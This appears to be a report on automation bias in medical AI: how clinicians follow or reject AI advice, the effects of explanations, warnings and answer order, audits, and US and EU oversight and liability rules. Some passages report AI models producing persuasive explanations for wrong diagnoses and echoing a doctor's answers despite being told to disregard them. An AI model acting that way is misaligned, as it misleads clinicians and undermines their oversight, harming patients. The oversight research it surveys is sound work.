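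Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the male patient and from 63% to 80% for the female patient. At first, only 12% of the physicians chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Most would have ordered a stress test within two or three days, and about a quarter would have sent the patient home for a week.

The trial used a single case with no planted errors, so it shows that doctors will change their minds but doesn't test whether they can tell when they should. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI. The researchers later found that a newer version of ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed the mistake most of the physicians had started with.

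Doctors can also give good advice too little weight. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial of 50 physicians. Those with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than those with only conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone did better than either group. More recent results are more favorable. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion. It also cites meta-analyses in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one, though the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

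In the radiography experiment reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, it rose by 13.0 and fell by 9.6. If an AI were right nine times in ten, those figures would imply an average gain of about 12 points for all participants and 11 for students. Even people who follow too much bad advice can be much more accurate on average if the software is accurate enough, though the average gain doesn't help the patients whose cases the AI gets wrong.

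### What happens in real practice

Outside experiments, hospitals seldom know which recommendations were wrong, so they can't easily count how many wrong ones clinicians accepted, but they can count how many recommendations clinicians used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals at a New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of AI-written drafts. They didn't necessarily read and reject the rest, because the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. A low acceptance rate can come from careful review or from ignoring the software, as with the drug alerts that doctors override.

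Upton and colleagues measured doctors' decisions directly in a trial of 4,907 patients. It tested whether AI helped doctors decide who should have coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the trial did not show that decisions with AI were at least about as good as decisions without it, and it found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity. The result doesn't show whether the doctors followed bad advice, disregarded good advice or learned little from the AI.

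Regular use of AI may also weaken the skill a reviewer needs. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI can mark possible ones on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. According to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the study covered four Polish centers between September 2021 and March 2022, and the centers introduced AI in late 2021.

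Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterward, according to HMP Global Learning Network. That is six fewer patients in every 100, with an uncertainty range of about two to 10. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

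The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so other changes could have contributed to the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, made this point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). For example, doctors might have had a heavier workload in the second period and examined each patient less carefully. The study adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that wouldn't correct for workload. A few months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may still have been able to see adenomas but got used to searching less thoroughly, which would be easier to reverse.

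Other evidence suggests the opposite. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results on AI-assisted colonoscopy a "reassuring signal." Software that marks adenomas could plausibly teach doctors to recognize them, particularly if the doctors look before checking the marks.

Besides whether skill declines, hospitals would need to know how much checking ability an organization needs when an automated check fails, how long that ability lasts and how long it takes to rebuild. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) lists these three questions as ones research hasn't answered. A hospital could start by having clinicians do some cases without the software and comparing their results from year to year.

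### Can review add more errors than it removes?

Reviewers sometimes change correct advice. How much this matters depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose software recommends 1,000 doses and 50 are wrong. If reviewers correct 60% of the wrong doses, they fix 30 and leave 20. If they also change 2% of the 950 correct doses to wrong ones, they add 19 errors, so 39 doses are wrong after review instead of 50.

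If better software gets only 10 doses wrong, the same reviewers make things worse:

| Wrong before review | Caught | Missed | Correct doses made wrong | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 32 | 19 | 13 | 19 | 32 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 22 |

At these rates, review stops helping once the software gets fewer than about 32 doses in 1,000 wrong. As the software improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct doses that they might change to wrong ones. If only 10 doses in 1,000 were wrong, review would help only if reviewers made less than about 0.6% of the correct doses wrong.

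The calculation counts every error as equally harmful, which is rarely true. If the six errors that reviewers catch are tenfold overdoses, and the 20 they introduce are changes from 20 units of insulin to 18, the review is worthwhile. With 10 wrong doses, review does more good than harm if the caught errors are on average more than about 3.3 times as harmful as the introduced ones. A hospital therefore needs to know which errors its reviewers catch as well as how many.

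It also assumes that reviewers still catch 60% of wrong doses and wrongly change 2% of correct ones. The research on rare signals suggests that reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors as errors became less common. If they caught only 30% of the 10 wrong doses, 27 doses would be wrong after review. But they might also change fewer correct doses as they came to trust the software, which would lower that number.

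Neither rate comes from a study, and actual rates vary widely. The physicians in the intensive care simulation stopped 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones. At those rates, they would stop about eight of the 10 wrong doses and 287 of the 990 correct ones. Stopping a correct dose isn't necessarily an error, because the physician may choose another safe one, but it takes time and could delay treatment.

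A hospital could spoil fewer doses by requiring a second person to confirm any change to a recommendation, or by reviewing fewer doses. If the software could pick out 100 doses that included eight of the 10 wrong ones, and a pharmacist reviewed only those, as accurately as before, about seven doses would end up wrong instead of 24.

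## Which ways of presenting advice help clinicians catch errors?

A hospital or software maker can change what clinicians see before they approve a recommendation, and when they see it. A good change helps clinicians reject more wrong advice without making them reject more correct advice, so a fair test has to include both kinds of advice. Many tests report only overall accuracy, which can rise just because clinicians follow software that is usually right.

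### Explanations

In theory, a clinician who sees the reasons for a recommendation will notice when those reasons don't fit the patient. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

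In one experiment, 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI advising them was right about 10 of the 12. Some people saw only its answer and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

| Change in laypeople's accuracy (percentage points) | AI right | AI wrong |
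|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. The language model wrote them to support whatever answer the AI had given. When the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the text pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match, which was partly true and is a real warning sign of melanoma. Such an explanation can persuade people without helping them tell whether the AI is right, because the language model would have written equally fluent reasons for a correct answer. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, laypeople found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

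In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph without a list to choose from. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points when they saw only the AI's answer and by 18 when they also saw a written explanation, although the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. Wrong answers from the AI barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

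That conclusion may be too generous. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice had few chances to change a correct answer. The study tested each type of explanation on roughly 100 wrong AI answers, and at that rate the physicians would have got only about 11 of those cases right on their own. A better sign of expertise is that medical students relied on the AI more when doing the same task.

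Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) had already cast doubt on whether explanations help. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, they asked hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. When the researchers deliberately biased the predictions, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 points to 61.7%. With explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, too small a difference to show that the explanations helped.

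*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports the most favorable result. In it, 101 US radiologists received 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 19.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their claim that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot its errors. When the diagnosis and the reasons for it were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 31% of the time with little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%). Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's correctness,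 but the advantage was no longer significant when they compared only cases in which GPT-4 did equally well in every format.

### Reasons a clinician can check

Research outside medicine suggests that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For example, if an insulin program displays "0.2 × 154 kg = 31 units," a nurse can look at the patient and judge whether 154 kilograms is plausible. The message "This dose reflects the patient's weight and diagnosis" is true, but it would not help the nurse catch a wrong weight because it would read the same if the weight were correct.

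Makers of medical AI could test whether clinicians use its explanations by swapping in bad ones. If doctors accept the AI's advice as readily with bad explanations as with real ones, the explanations aren't helping them check it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the explanations attached to an AI's insulin doses without telling the doctors. The method is sound, but the test used only 10 cases, too few to settle much.

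This is a problem for rules that rely on disclosure, such as the FDA's criterion 4. A fluent justification could look like a basis for review and still make a wrong answer harder to reject. But none of these experiments tested the disclosures the FDA recommends, and clinicians can check some of those, such as the inputs and any missing data, against the patient. The FDA would have better grounds for relying on disclosure if it asked makers to show that disclosure helps users catch more errors.

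### One recommendation or several?

In 2022 the FDA argued that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than one from a list, but two experiments from 2026 suggest that a list can be worse.

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, some radiologists saw five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood and each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they chose it at least 63% of the time, about twice as often as radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what might be missing.

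Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied treatment rather than diagnosis in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for difficult sepsis cases. Five specialists had rated every possible choice. The AI's advice was often poor because the researchers had picked the kind of case it handled badly.

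| What the physician saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Would have, by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56% | 32% |
| Two or three options to consider | 48% | 31% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43% | 43% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did better than physicians who saw no advice, but that difference could be due to chance. They often improved a poor recommendation by choosing a treatment one step away from it, for example by keeping the fluids and changing the drug. One physician wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient." Poor advice about which options to avoid steered some physicians away from good treatments.

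Lists can still be useful for other purposes. RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making* describes a trial by Gemma Altinger and colleagues in which physicians saw either one alternative to a patient's current plan or two to four. Medical Economics reports that physicians were nearly twice as likely to move a patient off an opioid when they saw several safer painkillers. But every alternative was appropriate, so the trial couldn't show whether a list helps physicians catch a bad alternative.

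### Traffic lights for doubtful advice

A warning that appears only on doubtful advice could direct a clinician's attention to the cases that need it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They had 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, diagnose six written cases, and randomly assigned them to work with or without the warnings. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

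Physicians in the warning group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a colored signal next to each recommendation. The Lahore University of Management Sciences explains in the trial's registration that three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The signal was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green at 100%.

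The warning group scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. In the earlier trial by Qazi's team, planted errors lowered scores by about 14 points, so the warnings may recover a useful part of that loss. The benefit could also be very small, and the warning trial can't show whether it came from the colors or from the reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

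The overall score combines cases with and without errors, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also made physicians reject correct advice. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than mistakes a language model makes by itself. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which could be as confident when rating its own mistake as when making it. If all three models made the same mistake, the doctor would see a green light on wrong advice, which is probably worse than seeing no light.

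### Who answers first?

Asking clinicians to decide before they see the software's answer should reduce anchoring. A nurse who has written down "about 14 units" is much more likely to question a recommendation of 31. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this approach reduced overreliance in research outside medicine.

The main clinical test is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a 2026 paper by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They gave a version of GPT-4 custom instructions to analyze each case separately from the clinician, then compare the two analyses and criticize both. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. In one group, the AI answered first. In the other, the physicians answered using ordinary references, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

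| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing AI | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points. Answering before seeing the AI also took longer. After the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, answering first added about a minute and a half to a case of ten and a half minutes, or half an hour over 20 patients.

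The trial had no planted errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as physicians using it. Anchoring on the AI usually helps in that case, so the results can't show which order is better when the AI is wrong. Among physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis improved the diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, which included wrong AI advice, final accuracy was about the same whether physicians made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. But among physicians who saw written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. That is a reasonable choice where wrong advice could do serious harm, but the evidence is weaker than the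 recommendation suggests.

When the doctor answers first, the AI's answer can also become less independent if the AI sees the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first, but in 48% when it had already seen them, even though it was instructed to disregard them. A doctor who has made a mistake could take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating the doctor's answer. The software could avoid this by saving its own answer before it receives the doctor's.

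### Software that critiques the clinician's plan

A program can also wait until the clinician has written a plan before pointing out problems. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses a language model called AI Consult this way. Korom and colleagues describe it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) as a safety net that runs automatically at key points, such as when the clinician enters a diagnosis or treatment.

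This remedy has had the largest test with real patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of training, to work with or without the software, and enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the software and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the results favored the software but were compatible with no benefit. Experts who reviewed the notes judged the treatment plans to be better with the software. The median visit took 11 minutes in both groups.

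Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the software's most serious alerts. They rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The clinicians had followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

Nearly all the advice was good, so most of the 716 unjustified responses must have been to advice the clinicians should have followed more closely. A hospital that looked only for automation bias would have missed them. Some clinicians may have known something that wasn't in the notes, such as that a patient couldn't afford a drug, but that is unlikely to explain most of these responses.

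### Hard limits and required reasons

A hard limit stops an order whether or not the clinician notices a problem. It works better for extreme errors, like the dangerous doses in the intensive care simulation by Festor and colleagues, than for errors that look like ordinary orders. The right limit depends on the stage of treatment. At a starting dose of 0.2 units of insulin per kilogram, only patients over 150 kilograms should start on more than 30 units, so a 30-unit limit on first doses would catch the 31-unit error and rarely block a correct dose. A few months later, the same limit would block correct doses for many patients.

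The clinical evidence on hard stops, which block an order instead of only warning about it, comes from ordinary prescribing software. In a 2010 paper in Archives of Internal Medicine, Brian Strom and colleagues reported a randomized trial of a nearly absolute block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that makes it more dangerous. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the blocks, compared with 14% of the warnings shown to a second group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A hard stop therefore needs a fast way around it, such as a call to a pharmacist.

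Requiring clinicians to justify a decision works by making them stop and think, and by leaving a record for colleagues. Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested this in a trial published in JAMA in 2016. When clinicians prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that didn't call for one, the software prompted them for a reason and added it to the patient's record. Unnecessary prescribing fell from 23% to 5%. It also fell in the comparison practices, from 24% to 13%, so the requirement accounts for about seven points of the 18-point drop.

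That trial required a reason for doing something doubtful. Many hospitals ask for a reason only when a clinician overrides the software, which makes accepting its advice easier. The labeling experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that people correct fewer mistakes when accepting is easier, so accepting and overriding should take equal effort.

Clinicians who had to give a reason for every acceptance would probably just type "agree" hundreds of times. A nurse who had to enter the patient's weight before confirming the first insulin dose, however, would be doing part of the review. Nobody seems to have tested such a requirement with AI advice, and it would have to be limited to a few important decisions so that it didn't become routine too.

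### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of wrong doses and work independently, together they catch 84%. But reviewers often miss the same errors for the same reason. A second nurse who sees a plausible dose of 31 units, already approved by a colleague, has even less reason to look up the patient's weight. The second reviewer should therefore check the patient's chart before seeing the first reviewer's decision.

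Xu and colleagues suggest getting a second human opinion when the AI significantly changes a clinician's first assessment, though they didn't test this. The rule works only if clinicians record an answer before seeing the AI's. In the knee-scan experiment, clinicians changed their diagnosis to match the AI's in about one reading in eight, which gives a rough idea of how many second opinions would be needed. Roughly one in seven of those changes was a mistake.

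### Sending only some cases for closer review

Selective referral means that software sends uncertain cases for more human review than routine ones. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, gives it better clinical evidence than most of these remedies. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, AI scored the mammograms, two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest with the AI's help. Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025 that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced readings by 44%. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial doesn't support leaving the low-scoring ones to software alone.

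The software also has to identify uncertain cases. When Sivaraman and colleagues checked their sepsis model against the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the doctors' decisions. The advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many parts of the body and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. Severe illness alone made no clear difference. A hospital could identify and flag the first two groups before anyone knows the right treatment, as the researchers propose, but they haven't tested whether a flag improves decisions.

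A rule that refers cases to a clinician when the software's confidence is low wouldn't catch the insulin error. The software applied its formula correctly to the wrong weight, so nothing in the calculation was uncertain. To catch the error, the software would have to compare the new weight with the one from the patient's last visit.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security agencies insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. A hospital could similarly show a nurse an occasional wrong dose and cancel it before anyone could give it. This directly measures how often reviewers catch errors and might also keep them alert when real errors are rare.

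Researchers routinely plant errors in simulations. Planting them during real care is an idea borrowed from aviation security, and it would need careful safeguards. A planted dose must never reach a patient, even if the network fails. Experts also have to agree that the dose is wrong. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, researchers built six sepsis cases for an intensive care simulation and first tested them on other doctors, who agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings.

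The number of planted errors also affects how precisely the test measures the catch rate. If nurses catch 30 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. That is precise enough to tell a ward that checks from one that doesn't, but not to judge individual nurses. Planting the errors in a training copy of the software would be safer, although nurses who know they are being tested will probably look harder.

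### How a hospital can recognize routine acceptance

The overall acceptance rate is the easiest thing to measure and one of the least informative. Here are two imaginary wards that each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 890 of 950 | 855 of 950 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
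| Share of rejected recommendations that were wrong | 40% | 5% |
| Share of accepted recommendations that were wrong | 1% | 5% |

Staff in both wards accept 90% of recommendations, but four and a half times as many errors get through in ward B, where staff reject one recommendation in 10 regardless of whether it is right.

Experts could run a practical audit based on the last two rows by judging a random sample of 50 rejected and 200 accepted recommendations from each ward. In ward A, they would expect about 20 of the rejected recommendations and two of the accepted ones to be wrong. In ward B, they would expect two or three wrong among the rejected and 10 among the accepted. Clinicians' review isn't separating good advice from bad if the advice they reject is no more likely to be wrong than the advice they accept.

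Computer logs can also show, for example, whether a nurse opened the weight and glucose readings before confirming a dose. Speed is a weaker sign of careful checking. In the knee-scan experiment, clinicians were both faster and more accurate with AI. Similarly, a nurse who has just weighed the patient can properly approve a dose in seconds. But if approvals take 20 seconds at the start of a shift and two at the end, the hospital should audit the late ones separately.

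The experts should judge each recommendation without knowing what the clinician did with it, because they might otherwise give a colleague the benefit of the doubt. They also need information that the clinician had but the software didn't, or they will count a well-founded override as a mistake.

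## Which other rules require a human decision, and who answers for an error?

In the US, the FDA regulates medical products, states license clinicians and regulate how they practice, and courts decide who pays when a patient sues over an injury. For example, the FDA can ask a software maker to show the patient's weight next to a recommended insulin dose, but it can't discipline a nurse who doesn't look at the weight. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act reinforces this division by leaving practitioners free to use any legally marketed device as they judge best for a patient.

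If a nurse gives 31 units of insulin instead of 14, the FDA may examine whether the device's screen was confusing, and the state nursing board may examine whether the nurse met professional standards. Only a court would consider the nurse, the hospital and the device maker together, and only if the patient sued.

State licensing laws generally allow only a licensed person to diagnose and treat patients. McGuireWoods expects these laws to keep clinical AI in a supporting role, although Utah has relaxed its rules for the prescription-renewal pilot.

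### What state laws make a person do

Licensing laws don't usually specify what a clinician has to do with a program's advice. Some newer state laws do:

| Law | Who must act | When | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030, on AI-written messages | A licensed provider or the clinic | Before the patient gets the message | The provider reads and reviews it, or the clinic adds a disclaimer and says how to reach a person |
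| California SB 1120, on health insurance | A physician or other qualified professional | Before an insurer denies, delays or changes care as medically unnecessary | That person makes the decision |
| Texas SB 1188, on AI in diagnosis and treatment | The practitioner using the AI | When AI helps create a patient's record | The practitioner reviews the record to the medical board's standards and tells patients about the AI |
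| Illinois HB 1806, on therapy | A licensed therapist | Before using an AI-written treatment plan | The therapist reviews and approves the plan |

The California laws took effect in January 2025 and the other two later that year.

AB 3030 covers messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, but not appointment reminders or bills. It doesn't strictly require a human decision, because a clinic can send an unreviewed message with a disclaimer that AI wrote it. A message that a provider has reviewed doesn't need the disclaimer.

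That exemption depends on a check that often fails. In the study by Biro and colleagues, doctors sent faulty AI-written replies unedited. Under the California law, those replies would need no disclaimer if the doctors had read and reviewed them, and the law doesn't define "reviewed." Still, the exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message, and patients might stop noticing a disclaimer that appeared on everything.

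SB 1120 requires more of the reviewer, who must make the decision rather than just review a draft. Federal rules for private Medicare plans also require a physician or other qualified professional to review a denial based on medical necessity. But neither sets a minimum time per case, so an insurer could still give one doctor hundreds of denials to approve in a day.

The future of state AI laws is less certain. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on such laws from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override many of them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so clinics have to follow these laws unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

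### Federal rules on transparency and discrimination

Two other federal rules deal with the software clinicians use, but neither requires anyone to review a recommendation. One came from the office that certifies electronic health records. Since January 2025, this rule has required makers of certified systems to tell users about the AI tools they supply, such as each tool's purpose, the data behind it and how well it performed in tests. In December 2025, the office proposed removing much of this requirement. A hospital should check whether that proposal has become final before relying on getting this information.

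The other rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health care. The final version, issued in 2024, requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination by algorithms, according to the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, which opposed an earlier version. For example, some older formulas for kidney function adjusted for race, which made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. A clinic could comply by checking whether its software uses such a formula and, if so, replacing it.

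The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* objects that the rule exposes physicians to penalties for relying on someone else's algorithm. The objection has some force for a small practice that can't examine a maker's data. But "reasonable efforts" is a flexible standard, and asking the maker how the tool performs in different patient groups is at least one such effort, which the penalty gives buyers a reason to make.

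### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

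Article 26 separately requires the hospital or other organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover most of what a reviewer needs, but neither mentions time to review, unless "support" includes it. They also don't require a clinician to approve each output, so an insulin pump that adjusts itself could comply if someone can supervise and stop it.

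The duty to make users aware of automation bias could be weak. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, many students relied on faulty alerts despite such a warning. A maker that only adds a warning to its manual might therefore meet the wording of the duty without preventing many errors. Regulators would learn more by asking for a test of whether users catch planted mistakes.

The Act treats medical AI as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, which is the case for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Under the original text, these duties would apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2, 2028, and negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states provisionally agreed on that date in May 2026. The Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part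 of the Act where Article 14 would not apply to them directly.

### Following wrong advice, rejecting right advice

A US patient who sues a clinician for malpractice generally has to show that the care fell below the professional standard and that this caused the injury. Following a program's advice does not by itself prove or excuse negligence. In the insulin case, the jury would have to decide whether a reasonable nurse would have checked the weight before giving 31 units.

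A clinician who rejects good advice but provides the usual care faces less legal risk. Suppose software correctly recommends an unusually high dose for a patient, and the doctor gives the normal dose, which doesn't work. The doctor has probably still met the standard of care. W. Nicholson Price II, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in JAMA in 2019 that this makes it legally safest for doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. That could change if following the software becomes the usual practice.

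Jurors may not apply the standard strictly. In a 2021 study in the Journal of Nuclear Medicine, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. They did not show a similar preference for physicians who rejected a recommendation of unusual care.

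In a 2025 study in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 mock jurors a written case in which a radiologist had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer, and varied what the AI had found.

| Jurors who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist didn't use AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. Mock jurors were much more likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had found the problem, but an AI that also missed it gave the radiologist little protection. Real juries hear experts and argue with each other, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a trial.

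The pattern could still affect how doctors work. In the earlier screening example, 99 of the software's 108 alarms are false. A radiologist is right to dismiss those 99, but a patient is most likely to sue if the radiologist also dismisses one of the nine correct alarms. Fear of a lawsuit could push radiologists to order more tests whenever the software marks something. In the brain-bleed case, jurors blamed the radiologist less when the researchers told them how often the AI raised false alarms, so a hospital has good reason to keep a record of that rate.

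### When the maker is liable

A patient can also sue the maker, usually by arguing that the software had a defective design or inadequate warnings. Courts have not always treated software as a product under product liability law. Cohen told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to get information about how an AI works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, or to prove that the AI caused the harm. The parties may also blame each other.

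FDA review can also protect the maker. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. But it had ruled in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't, because the FDA only compares the device with an older one. The makers of Glucommander, EndoTool and UpDoc therefore lack most of that protection. So do makers of decision support that the law excludes from the definition of a device.

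A label that tells clinicians to review every recommendation also helps the maker in other ways. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a maker can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. The maker can also argue that the clinician's failure to check caused the injury. That argument is weaker for an app like UpDoc, which gives its instructions to the patient.

The instruction to review may also appear in a contract. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death after screening with a tool for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't held liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Other contracts include indemnification clauses, under which a hospital might agree to cover the maker's costs if a patient sues. Such a clause doesn't stop the patient from suing the maker,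 but the hospital may end up paying.

A warning label shouldn't excuse every design, and American product liability law generally doesn't accept one as a substitute for a safer design that was reasonably available. "Always verify the dose" is a poor defense if the maker knows that nurses approve doses in seconds and could easily have made the program flag a weight that had more than doubled since the last visit. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

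The EU has made such claims easier. Its new product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, expressly covers software. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove a defect, a court can presume one under certain conditions. This partly addresses the problem Cohen describes, which US patients still face.

### The dispute of October 2026

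Responsibility for mistakes became a pressing issue in comments on the FDA's discussion paper about generative AI devices. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the tools' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, also called for manufacturer accountability, according to Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*.

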